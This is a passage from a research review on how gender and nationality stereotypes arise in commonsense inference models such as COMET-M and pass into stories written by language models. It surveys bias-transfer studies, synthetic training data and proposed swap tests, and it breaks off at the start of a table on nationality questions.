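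One weakness of the comparison is that the model with the language model was also much more accurate, putting the right answer first about 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the best of the others. A model that is usually wrong about everyone can show only a small gap between groups. For example, a model that recognises 10% of male lawyers and 5% of female ones has a gap of only 5 points, while a far more useful model that recognises 80% and 60% has a gap of 20.

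The test data was also small, with 871 men and 149 women. It included only six female lawyers and one female footballer, so a model could recognise only 0% or 100% of the female footballers. Schwertmann and colleagues gave every occupation equal weight in the average, so the one female footballer counted as much as all 34 female politicians. The result fits the idea that language models add bias, but it adds little to the evidence from COMET.

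### What the pretraining text contributes

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* that choosing a language model trained on less biased text, the obvious advice if pretraining matters, is harder than it sounds. They trained twelve versions of BERT, an older language model, in four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters, using text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages) or both.

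They measured gender stereotypes with sentences such as "she is a nurse", using a score that Steed and colleagues had also used:

B = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p_she and p_he are the probabilities of each pronoun when the sentence names the occupation, and π_she and π_he are the probabilities when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by π_she and π_he corrects for a model that gives "he" a higher probability everywhere. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 30% and "he" 60% when the occupation is hidden, but gives "she" 60% and "he" 30% when the occupation is "nurse". The score is then log(0.6/0.3) − log(0.3/0.6), or about 1.4, which is a strong association between nurses and women.

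As the models grew, gender stereotypes became slightly stronger in those trained on Wikipedia and seemed to become weaker in those trained on Common Crawl, while there was no consistent trend in those trained on the mixture. For the second measure, the models completed sentences about some 50 identity groups. The completions became more negative with model size whatever the training text, and were most negative from the models trained on Common Crawl. Those models often produced words such as "stupid" and "insane", while the Wikipedia models tended to produce "injured" and "wounded".

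The differences between the models partly match differences in their pretraining texts. Wikipedia linked "professor" with male pronouns more strongly than Common Crawl did, but Common Crawl was more negative about nearly every group. Pretraining on Wikipedia could therefore make a model less negative about minorities but more stereotyped about gender. If nationality words follow the same pattern as the identity words in this study, reducing the pronoun bias and the nationality bias that COMET-M warns about might each require a different pretraining text. However, the models were small and Ali and colleagues trained them for only 8,000 steps, so the trends may not hold for larger models.

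### Does the bias survive fine-tuning?

A bias in a pretrained model matters here only if it persists after fine-tuning. The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that it does persist, and the paper by Steed and colleagues is best known as a challenge to this hypothesis.

The correlations in their data were consistent with the hypothesis. Occupations that RoBERTa associated more strongly with women before fine-tuning tended to be those in which it did relatively well on women's biographies afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. For identity terms and toxicity, the correlation was 0.59. But these correlations could also arise because the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data come from the same culture and contain the same stereotypes.

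To tell the two sources of bias apart, the researchers altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its representations of words, applied an algorithm meant to remove bias, or skipped pretraining. These changes greatly affected the bias before fine-tuning but hardly affected it afterwards. The main exception was that adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly lowered the typical false alarm rate for toxicity, though not for the worst-affected terms, such as "gay".

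A regression analysis supported the same conclusion. A 10% higher share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with about 6.5% higher model success with women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained bias by as much as the algorithm had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this measure. Ali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about toxicity. After fine-tuning, their larger models produced fewer false alarms regardless of training text, but "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" remained outliers across model sizes and training texts.

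Pretrained associations make little difference when the fine-tuning data contains plenty of examples that mention the groups, because the model learns from those examples. If the data never mentions the groups, the model's associations with them can come only from pretraining. This explains the apparent contradiction between these findings and the experiment in which the bias survived the removal of every identity term. COMET's training on PersonX is much closer to the case with no mentions, so the paper's headline result is less reassuring about COMET than it might seem.

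The kind of task may also matter. To make a classifier, Steed and colleagues added a new component to RoBERTa that had to learn from scratch how to turn the model's representations into labels. COMET keeps its language model's original task of predicting words, so it could express associations from pretraining more directly. Steed and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they measured how RoBERTa predicted words after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data explained most of the remaining bias in those predictions too. They warn that their results may not apply to tasks other than classification, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a commonsense model.

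There is also evidence that an intermediate round of training can have lasting effects, which is relevant to COMET-M because it uses an earlier COMET. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) first trained a model to be less biased and then fine-tuned it for other tasks. They found that the reduction in bias could carry over, though they note that challenges remain. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their results, since in both cases fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. If fine-tuning can pass on a reduction in bias, it can presumably pass on an increase, so whatever COMET learned from ATOMIC 2020 could still affect COMET-M.

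### When a language model writes the inferences

Developers can save a lot of money by having a language model write their training data. For *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write about 100,000 everyday situations and GPT-3.5 write questions and inferences about them. They then fine-tuned T5, another pretrained language model, on the roughly 2.2 million results. The data cost about $400 to generate, compared with an estimated $40,000 for ATOMIC 2020.

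In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether such data contains the same stereotypes as data from crowd workers. They recreated part of SNLI, the collection in which Rudinger and colleagues had found gender stereotypes. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that the crowd workers had received, and each model wrote new captions for about a third of the original ones. Proebsting and Poliak then used pointwise mutual information, as Rudinger and colleagues had, to find the words that were associated with each group.

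The gender associations were much the same as before. In GPT-4's captions, "woman" was associated with "oven", "baking" and "cookies", and "men" with "football", "gym" and "skyscraper". In Mistral's, "woman" was associated with "baby" and "sewing", and "men" with "boxing" and "fighting". There were exceptions, such as a link between "woman" and "scientist" in some of the Llama and Mistral captions. The models don't seem to have copied the stereotypes from SNLI word for word, because their captions shared only about 20% of their words with the human ones.

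Proebsting and Poliak found no clear stereotypes for race or age. One possible reason is that the models mentioned race much less often than the crowd workers did. A commonsense model trained on such data would have few examples of racial groups and, much like one trained on PersonX, would have to rely on its own pretraining. The study didn't examine nationality separately, it used only one prompt, and all three models are now several generations old.

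Data from a language model can also be very repetitive. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly as an easy way to contradict a caption. A pattern that a model repeats can appear throughout the dataset, whereas a crowd worker's favourite stereotype can affect only the answers that worker writes.

In half of the cases, a program replaced the names and placeholders in NovaCOMET's situations with names drawn at random from a US government register. Drawing names at random keeps women's names from clustering around family events. But GPT-3.5 seems to have written its inferences after the names were in place, so it could give Maria a different motive from John, which the placeholder PersonX was meant to prevent.

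West and colleagues also trained a filter on 20,000 human judgements of whether an inference was plausible, and used it to discard less plausible inferences. The filter should remove nonsense, but it wasn't trained to remove stereotypes that people find plausible. Since the dataset is public, anyone can at least look for stereotypes in it, which isn't possible with GPT-3.5's private training data.

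COMET-M-Mimic could get a lower bias score than COMET-M simply because its inferences add less to the sentences they're based on. According to the COMET-M paper, ChatGPT's inferences stayed close to the original sentence, apparently to avoid assuming anything it didn't contain. An inference that mostly repeats the sentence leaves little room for a stereotype, but it is also less useful. Human raters considered only 23% of COMET-M-Mimic's inferences highly specific to the target event, compared with 62% for COMET-M.

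Even data from crowd workers may include text generated by language models. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of the workers on one summarization task had probably used a language model. COMET-M appeared the same year, and some of its annotators could have used one too.

### Finding the source in COMET-M

The COMET-M paper already describes most of the models that an investigation would need, because its makers built several versions for comparison.

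| Model | Starting point | Who or what wrote the added inferences |
|---|---|---|
| BART | none | none |
| COMET | BART | people, for short events |
| COMET-M-Split | COMET | COMET |
| COMET-M-Mimic | COMET | ChatGPT |
| COMET-M | COMET | people, for full sentences |

A tester could run the same swap test on all five models. A gap already present in BART probably comes from pretraining, and one that first appears in COMET probably comes from ATOMIC 2020. COMET-M and COMET-M-Mimic share a starting point, a set of training sentences and the training settings, so a difference between them should mostly come from the source of the inferences. COMET-M-Split was trained on inferences generated by COMET, which might reinforce stereotypes already present in COMET.

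BART isn't trained to answer this kind of question, so its output would be hard to compare with that of the other models. The tester could instead measure the probability that each model gives to a fixed answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "to be with the children" is 1.5 times as probable after "she" as after "he" in both BART and COMET, but three times as probable in COMET-M. Pretraining would then account for the ratio of 1.5, and COMET-M's own training data would have doubled it.

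The results may well differ between pronouns and nationalities. COMET-M's training sentences contain "he" and "she", so its annotators' assumptions could have changed how the model treats those pronouns. Most countries can appear only a few times in 500 news events, so training on them leaves BART's associations with Cubans, for example, largely uncorrected. The evidence from Steed and colleagues suggests that the commonsense data would matter more for pronouns and pretraining more for nationality, but nobody has tested this.

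The missing model is a version of BART trained directly on COMET-M's 21,454 training inferences, without training on ATOMIC 2020 first. Comparing it with COMET-M would show what the earlier COMET contributed, and training it on so few inferences wouldn't take long.

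## How a commonsense model's bias reaches generated stories

People seldom read a commonsense model's inferences directly. They read a story or chat reply that another model wrote using those inferences, so a bias in COMET matters mostly if it reaches that text. Nobody appears to have traced a bias from COMET's inferences to the finished text. But researchers have measured bias in the generated stories, and the designs of the systems show where a bias could enter or be lost.

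### Two routes from an inference to a story

Developers can add commonsense knowledge to a story generator by training it on a knowledge base, so that it needs no outside source of knowledge when it writes. Alternatively, they can leave the generator unchanged and supply inferences as it writes. The system takes an event, generates or looks up inferences about it, and passes them to the generator along with the story so far.

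Suppose the story is about a doctor who left the country after she spoke at a conference, and COMET tends to infer that such a woman wants to be with her children. On the second route, several steps affect what happens to that inference.

| Step | The bias could drop out if | The bias could grow if |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing relations | the system asks only what the doctor had to do first | it asks mainly about motives and traits |
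| Choosing inferences | it keeps several different motives | it keeps only the most probable one |
| Writing the story | the generator ignores the motive | the generator builds the whole plot on it |

The middle step can turn a small difference into a very large one. Suppose COMET gives "to be with the children" a probability of 40% after "she" and 35% after "he", and gives "to start a better job" 35% after "she" and 40% after "he". A system that always picks the most probable motive would assign the first to every woman and the second to every man, although the probabilities differ by only five percentage points.

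### Training a generator on commonsense statements

In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used templates to turn about 600,000 entries from ConceptNet and 574,000 from ATOMIC into plain sentences, such as "PersonX cooks spaghetti. PersonX wants to eat." They trained GPT-2 on these sentences and then on 88,344 five-sentence stories about everyday life. Given the first sentence of a story, the model writes the other four.

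The commonsense data changed the stories. Guan and colleagues counted how many knowledge base entries had both halves appear in each story. The average was 18.5 with the commonsense training and 14.0 without it. Human judges also found the version with the training more logical in 48% of comparisons and less logical in 29%. If ordinary statements about cars and tow trucks can influence a story this way, stereotyped ones presumably can too. But most of the matches occurred even without the commonsense data, so GPT-2 and the training stories must have supplied much of the same knowledge.

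The way the researchers prepared the training data could have added a gender bias that ATOMIC didn't have. They had replaced the names in the training stories with placeholders for male, female and unknown names. To make ATOMIC match, they replaced PersonX with the male placeholder and PersonY with the female one. PersonX is always the one who acts, so PersonX's compliment to PersonY became a man's compliment to a woman. The model was trained on more than half a million ATOMIC sentences in which men did things and women, if they appeared at all, mostly had things done to them.

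Later training on real stories, many with female protagonists, may have corrected this. An easy check would be to swap the two placeholders, retrain the model, and count how often women start the events in its stories.

### Negative stories about religions and nationalities

Mehrabi and colleagues tested this generator for bias by writing 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about people from XYZ", and filling them with the names of groups to make about 3,000 prompts. The generator produced about 12,000 sentences from these prompts, and the researchers scored the sentences for sentiment and regard.

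For some religious groups, up to 60% of the sentences were negative, while for others none were. The share also varied widely across nationalities and other origins. When asked whether Ukraine is a good place to live, the model generated "a lot of people are complaining about the way ukraine is going". A prompt about a trip to Korea produced a description of amazing food and a great time. Some of the favourable output was barely coherent, such as the claim that people in Germany "have a lot of germany skills".

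The results for the most extreme groups are less certain than the totals suggest. The 329 groups averaged only about nine prompts and 36 sentences each, and sentences from the same story tend to share a tone. Many prompts were also about what people think of a group, which invited generalizations, much as the single-word inputs did in the study's test of COMET.

The main gap is that Mehrabi and colleagues didn't run the same prompts through the generator without its commonsense training, so their test shows bias in the output but not its cause. The negative sentences could come from ConceptNet or ATOMIC, but they could equally come from GPT-2's pretraining or from the training stories. The comparison would have been fairly easy, because Guan and colleagues had already built a version without the commonsense data, which they used only to compare story quality.

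### Using COMET to read what stories imply

Measures of sentiment and regard can miss a stereotype that a story only implies. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* used COMET to make such implications explicit. The stories came from a version of GPT-2 with no commonsense component, so COMET could not have contributed to the bias it was used to measure.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same collection of everyday stories that Guan and colleagues used, and had it write 9,796 new stories from titles. A program identified the character mentioned most often as the protagonist, and the pronouns indicated the protagonist's gender. GPT-2's stories had 3,619 male and 2,078 female protagonists, and most of the others were about "I" or "we". Human stories with the same titles had 4,231 male and 3,127 female protagonists. The male share of these protagonists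 was about 64% in GPT-2's stories and 58% in the human ones.

Next, the researchers replaced all the characters with anonymous labels. "Tina made spaghetti for her boyfriend" became "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA". From this, COMET inferred that the protagonist was friendly and wanted to feed someone. The researchers collected inferences about the protagonist's traits, feelings and motives, and about how each character's actions made the others feel.

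To score the traits, they measured how close each inferred word was to lists of words about appearance or intellect:

S(x, L) = (1/|L|) Σ cos(e(x), e(a))

x is the inferred word, L is the list, a is each word on it, and e turns a word into a vector, a series of numbers that reflects how people use it. The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions, so "pretty" should score high against the appearance list.

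Male protagonists scored higher for intellect and female protagonists for appearance in both the human stories and GPT-2's, but the appearance gap was larger in GPT-2's. Women's motives more often concerned the body, sex and family, while men's more often concerned leisure, money, power, risk and death. Gender was linked to risk, death and anxiety only in GPT-2's stories. Protagonists' overall feelings hardly differed by gender, but women were more likely to make other characters feel good.

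The researchers also tested whether classifiers could predict the protagonist's gender. One was right 57% of the time using the anonymous text, and another was right 68.15% of the time using COMET's inferences. The researchers take the second figure as a sign of substantial implicit bias, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first classifier used simple word counts from one sentence, while the second was a fine-tuned BERT model that used the inferences for a whole story. Also, if the test stories had the same mix of genders as the full set, always predicting "male" would be right about 64% of the time.

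COMET had no information about a protagonist's gender beyond what the anonymous text revealed, since it received only that text. The higher accuracy must therefore come from the stronger classifier, the longer input, or COMET making existing clues easier to use.

The paper also cautions that COMET itself may introduce bias. With the pronouns removed, COMET couldn't treat "she" and "he" differently, but it could still interpret typically female activities in a stereotyped way. For example, if it infers "caring" from any act of cooking, a man who cooks gets the same label, but if women cook more often in the stories, they will look more caring on average than a human reader would have judged.

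The comparison with human stories partly addresses this problem. COMET generated the inferences for both sets, so if the gap in appearance is larger in GPT-2's stories, the stories themselves must differ in some way. The size of the gap within either set is less reliable. Having people write inferences for a few hundred of the anonymous stories would show how much COMET adds to the gap.

### Supplying inferences while a model writes

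COMET is less central to text generation than it was. In *Before and After ChatGPT*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 146 studies of dialogue systems for emotional support, published from 2020 to May 2024. The earlier systems were mostly specialised models, often with an external source of knowledge, while the later ones increasingly used general-purpose language models. Researchers still build systems with COMET or its data.

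Qi (2026), in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, uses the BART version of COMET in a system that replies to people describing emotional experiences. COMET infers what the person intended, needed, wants and feels, and what happened to them. It does this once for the conversation and once for a short description of the situation. The system doesn't use xAttr, the relation for traits, so a judgment such as "untrustworthy" has fewer ways to enter the reply.

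The system then gives each of the five relations a weight:

α_r = 5 × exp(s_r) / Σ exp(s_j)

where s_r is a learned score for how relevant relation r is to the conversation, and the sum runs over all five relations. The weights average 1. If the person's intention gets 40% of the total, its weight is 2, and a relation with 10% gets 0.5. A stereotyped motive could thus count double or half, depending on the conversation. The system also consults the weighted inferences again before each word, so a biased one may affect some words of the reply and not others.

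The weights depend on relevance, so they won't reliably remove stereotypes. For example, the inference that a mother misses her children may seem highly relevant to a conversation about her new job abroad. Qi's automatic measures cover fluency, variety and how well the system recognises emotions, but not bias.

For nationality, the clearest evidence that inferences can change a story comes from *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, which used GPT-4o instead of COMET to generate the inferences. Three smaller models wrote short stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, with and without GPT-4o's chains of if-then inferences about the country. Two people rated how well each story reflected local customs and values, on a scale from 1 to 10. With the chains, the average rating for stories in English rose for every combination of model and country. The largest increase was from 6.3 to 8.7, for Llama 3.1's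 stories about Egypt.

A stereotype could enter a story the same way an accurate custom does, and a rater might reward it as local colour. The researchers acknowledge this risk but didn't measure it, beyond noting that people who reviewed some of the inferences flagged only a minority as stereotyped or harmful.

Adding pictures to a commonsense dataset could reintroduce gender that the text leaves out. In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) attached images to 989,000 entries from ATOMIC 2020 and used the result for tasks including writing stories about pictures. "PersonX" has no gender, but a photograph of someone doing what PersonX does usually suggests one. About 72% of the phrases went through a process that finds images by web search, so the images may reflect who appears in pictures online.

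Kim and colleagues also found that extra knowledge can make a model less accurate. On a test of reasoning about images, text from ATOMIC 2020 lowered one model's accuracy from 65.3% to 62.7%, while knowledge chosen with the help of pictures raised it to 66.4%. They therefore added a component that can skip the knowledge when it doesn't help. The component could also block a biased inference, but only by accident, since it is designed to detect lower performance, not stereotypes.

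### COMET on news headlines

Some researchers run COMET on the kind of text that prompted the warning about country names in the COMET-M paper. In *A Commonsense-Infused Language-Agnostic Learning Framework for Enhancing Prediction of Political Polarity* (2022), Swati, Grobelnik and colleagues used COMET to predict the political leaning of 62,689 headlines in Czech, Finnish, Romanian, Slovenian and Swedish. They translated each headline into English, had COMET generate inferences, and translated the inferences back. Adding the inferences raised the best model's accuracy by 2.2%, from about 90%.

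For a Czech headline about hackers declaring war on Russia, COMET inferred that the hackers were aggressive and wanted revenge on Russia. For a Slovenian headline about an attack on Russia's central bank, it inferred that the attackers were malicious and wanted to make a statement. Swati and colleagues treat such inferences as clues to the newspaper's politics, but some of the difference between them may come from COMET's own associations. Translation can also add pronoun bias. Finnish uses the same word for "he" and "she", so the translation program has to choose between them before COMET receives the headline.

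Sittar, Mladenić and Grobelnik (*Profiling the news spreading barriers using news headlines*, 2023) used COMET's inferences and the sentiment of headlines to predict whether news crosses cultural, political and other barriers. They generated the inferences with Ismayilzada and Bosselut's toolkit. Adding both kinds of information raised the average score for geographical barriers from 0.59 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. They suggest using such predictions to recommend articles. A bias in COMET's inferences about a country could then affect which news about that country people see, even though readers never see the inferences.

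Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) place the most trust in COMET. In *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict*, they treat its output as "ground-truth knowledge". Their system extracts statements from an article, has COMET complete the same statements, and selects the one where COMET's version conflicts most with the article's. If the conflict is large enough, the system adds a sentence to the article that begins with "However" and gives COMET's version "instead of" the article's. A detector then learns to classify the expanded articles as real or fake.

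This works well for an article claiming that meat floss, a dried meat product, is made of cotton. But the system can also query COMET about people's motives and traits, where an accurate article may conflict with a stereotype. If COMET predicts that a woman would leave her job for her family, the system could add a "However" to a true report that she left to start a company. The detector might learn to ignore such corrections, because it trains on articles with known labels. But Wang and colleagues designed the system to select the largest conflict, so it is more likely to flag an article that fits COMET's predictions poorly.

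### An experiment that would show the bias passing through

To show that a generator picks up bias from added material, researchers need to keep the generator the same and change only that material. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) did this for question answering in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was, which can't be determined from the information given.

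Sixteen models answered questions about gender, first with no documents and then with ten short documents from a stereotyped, mixed or anti-stereotyped collection. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped answers, so zero means no preference.

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
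| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The stereotyped documents raised the score of all 16 models, including those with almost no initial bias, and the anti-stereotyped documents lowered the score of 13. On average, the documents had much less influence when the question contained enough information to answer it. This is a concern for story generation, because a story's opening seldom explains why somebody did something. However, many of the documents were blunt statements such as "women don't know how to drive", and COMET's inferences are usually milder. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other tasks.

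COMET-M and the generator both receive the pronoun, so a version for COMET-M would have to separate the pronoun's influence through COMET-M from its direct influence on the generator. The tester can do this by giving a story that opens with "she" the inferences that COMET-M produced for "he", with the pronouns changed to match, and vice versa. The invented figures below show in how many stories the doctor goes home to the family.

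| Story opens with | No inferences | Inferences produced for "he" | Inferences produced for "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 12% | 10% | 18% |
| she | 18% | 16% | 24% |

Without inferences, the gap between "he" and "she" is 6 points, which is the generator's own bias. In normal use, when each opening comes with its own inferences, the gap is 24 − 10 = 14 points. The other 8 points come from COMET-M, since switching from the "he" inferences to the "she" inferences adds 8 points whichever pronoun opens the story.

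The tester can then compare this with the bias in the inferences. If COMET-M gives a family motive 20 percentage points more often for "she", and the stories show a difference of 8 points, then 40% of the difference reaches the stories. A figure above 100% would mean that the generator strengthens the bias. A condition with irrelevant inferences of the same length would also help, because any added text may change a story.

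The same design works for nationality, although the inferences need more editing. Giving the generator a Canadian doctor who wants "to fly back to Havana" would muddle the story, so the tester would have to replace the city or leave that inference out.

For a generator trained on commonsense statements, the tester would instead train several copies. Some would be trained without the statements, some with the original statements, and some with the groups swapped, so that statements about Cubans become statements about Canadians and vice versa. If the negative stories are then about Canadians instead of Cubans, the bias came from the commonsense data. If they are still about Cubans, the generator probably learned the bias elsewhere.

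## Gender and nationality bias in text that language models write directly

A general language model such as ChatGPT can write a story without a commonsense model. If a user asks for a story about a doctor who leaves the country, the model has to invent a reason, which it writes into the plot instead of stating as a separate if-then inference. It also fills in other details that the request leaves open, such as the doctor's gender, income and family. Like COMET's inferences, these are guesses about a person, so the story can contain the biases described in the COMET-M warning.

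Gender and nationality biases are harder to measure in a story than in the output of a commonsense inference model, because a story may never state a character's motive. Researchers either ask the model direct questions about groups of people or have it write thousands of texts and count the patterns that recur. The two methods can produce very different results for the same model.

### Who does the cooking

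Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods most directly in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States whether men or women usually perform each of 22 roles, including occupations and household tasks. They asked eight language models the same questions, then had the models write material for films, videos and podcasts about, for example, a Kenyan person in one of those roles. The requests didn't mention gender, and the researchers recorded whether the main character was a man or a woman.

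The five general-purpose models' answers matched local opinion well, with an average correlation of 0.81, but their scripts did not. Across the 22 roles, the average share of men was 44% in the answers and 66% in the scripts. For cooks, the share was 16% in the answers and 79% in the scripts. The percentages for the answers are approximate because they come from a five-point scale, on which the researchers counted "most often men" as 75% male.

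A gap like this could arise even if the model's associations stayed the same. A script with one main character usually has to make that person a man or a woman. At the low temperature that Kazemi and colleagues used, a small majority could become a very large one, just as it could in a system that always picks COMET's most probable motive. But this effect would exaggerate female majorities as well as male ones, so it would have produced even more female cooks and can't explain why most of the cooks became men.

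The size of the shift towards men depended heavily on the language of the request. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, requests in English produced a small shift that wasn't statistically significant. The shift was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no shift in Hausa. A tester who changed only the nationality word in an English sentence would have missed most of the effect.

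GPT-5.1 was the only leading commercial model in the test. The other seven were open models, including three adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. OpenAI has since released newer models, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

A prompt can also mention gender without describing the characters. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write short bedtime stories for a child. The prompts differed only in the narrator, the family's country of origin, and whether the child was a girl or a boy. In the 62,873 usable stories, the researchers counted words from published lists of agency words, which concern initiative and influence, and communion words, which concern kindness and cooperation.

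| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

The last column compares stories with the same model, country and narrator. The difference for the most familiar stereotype, which links girls with family, is among the weakest in the table.

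To combine agency and communion in one figure, the researchers subtract one log ratio from the other:

RSA = log(A_son / A_daughter) − log(C_son / C_daughter)

A and C are the rates of agency and communion words, and RSA stands for recipient stereotype alignment. With the adjusted rates, RSA is 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, which means that the ratio of agency to communion words was about 16% higher in stories for sons. All 15 models with enough usable stories had a higher ratio for sons, although the difference for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest RSA, 0.402, which means its ratio was about 49% higher for sons.

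A 150-word story for a son would have about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than one for a daughter. No parent would notice such a small difference in a single story, but a child who hears one every night might hear a few hundred stories a year.

It's less clear that the characters in the stories behave differently. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation for agency was only 0.25, which could be chance. The counts also cover every character, and the main character of a story for a daughter may be a boy or an animal. The study didn't include stories by human authors, so it can't show whether the models stereotype more than people do.

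Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest model that wrote stories. The researchers also had a model they call GPT Astra-6 judge the 50 pairs, but its judgements agreed only weakly with the human raters'.

### Friendly texts about every country

Early tests of nationality bias relied heavily on the tone of the models' output, which soon became more positive. In *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to write 4,680 texts in English and Chinese about the people of 195 countries. On a sentiment scale where 1 is the most positive, the English texts averaged from 0.82 to almost 1, depending on the prompt and the temperature. Texts that Venkit and colleagues had generated with the older GPT-2 averaged 0.78 on the same scale.

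Almost every text scored near the top of the scale, so the scores couldn't show which countries were described less favorably. Zhu and colleagues therefore hid the names of the nationalities and gave human experts four Chinese texts at a time, asking which was the friendliest and which the most offensive. The experts tended to judge texts about African countries as more offensive, and texts about countries with higher incomes, happier people and higher human development as friendlier.

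All the texts in this comparison answered a question about what stereotypes people have about a nationality, so GPT-3.5 may have been reporting other people's prejudices, as requested. The English answers to the same question still show that sentiment can be a badly misleading measure. Their average sentiment was clearly positive, at 0.82 to 0.87, but a regard classifier labelled 76–78% of them negative.

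GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In a later study, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used a more natural task but tested only gpt-4o-mini, which is also dated. They asked it for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, changing only the nationality word in the request.

The stories were full of national symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine, but most had the same plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organising an event. In one story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances. The stories toned down real conflicts and contained almost no romance.

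These stories would probably score well on a swap test based on sentiment, since every country gets a gentle plot and a hopeful ending. Rettberg and Wigers see the sameness itself as a bias, because a single plot replaces the varied ways people tell stories around the world. Researchers on cultural commonsense make a similar complaint, that models apply one set of customs to everybody. The nationality word changed the scenery in these stories, mostly into clichés, but had little effect on the plot, where real knowledge of a country might have made a difference.

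### Finding stereotypes without naming them first

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) did not choose in advance which stereotypes to look for, because a test for a family stereotype can find only that stereotype. They gave 23 models one fact about a main character, such as "woman" or "immigrant", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Each model wrote a story of about 200 words for every combination in ten languages, for a total of roughly 650,000 stories. Three other language models then read each story and recorded what it revealed about the character, such as age, job, income and religion.

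The researchers looked for traits that turned up unusually often with a given fact, using a measure called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here a is the fact in the prompt and b is a trait the model added. As a made-up example, if 10% of all characters have an administrative job but 25% of the women do, the lift is 25 / 10 = 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations.

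Many of these were harmless, such as the link between being old and being retired. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype, and about 15% met the researchers' threshold. Every model produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Three of the 23 models linked women with administrative jobs, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. More capable models produced, if anything, slightly more.

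As in the study of cooks, the results depended on the language. For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A different stereotype about immigration appeared in several western European languages.

The method records regions of the world, not single countries, so it could find a stereotype about Latin Americans but not one about Cubans. Raters in Britain may not recognise a stereotype that people in India would find offensive. The method also can't separate characteristics that go together. In English, the models linked Christians with several unflattering traits, and Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that these Christians were often poor Latin American immigrants.

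The test covered 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, which makes it the broadest recent test of free writing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Lift would also work for COMET-M. A tester could sort its inferences into types of motive and calculate how much more common each type is after "she" than overall. This might reveal differences nobody had thought to look for, but the types would still need to be specific enough to distinguish, say, fleeing a government from fleeing a war.

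### Direct questions about where people come from

Most of the recent evidence on individual nationalities comes from direct questions. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes an estate agent selling an Indian family's home and an Iraqi family's home, and asks which is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown". They then replaced each nationality with a typical first name, so the homes belonged to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. They chose ten names for each of 68 nationalities.

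For questions that can't be answered from the text, the bias score is

B = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of stereotyped answers among those that weren't "unknown". The score is zero if a model always answers "unknown", or if its wrong answers go against the stereotype as often as they follow it. Replacing the nationality with a name lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.035 to 0.006 and Claude Haiku's from 0.290 to 0.091.

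Splitting the score into its two parts shows where the improvement came from. The shares of stereotyped answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong answers, nationality | Wrong answers, name | Stereotyped share, nationality | Stereotyped share, name |
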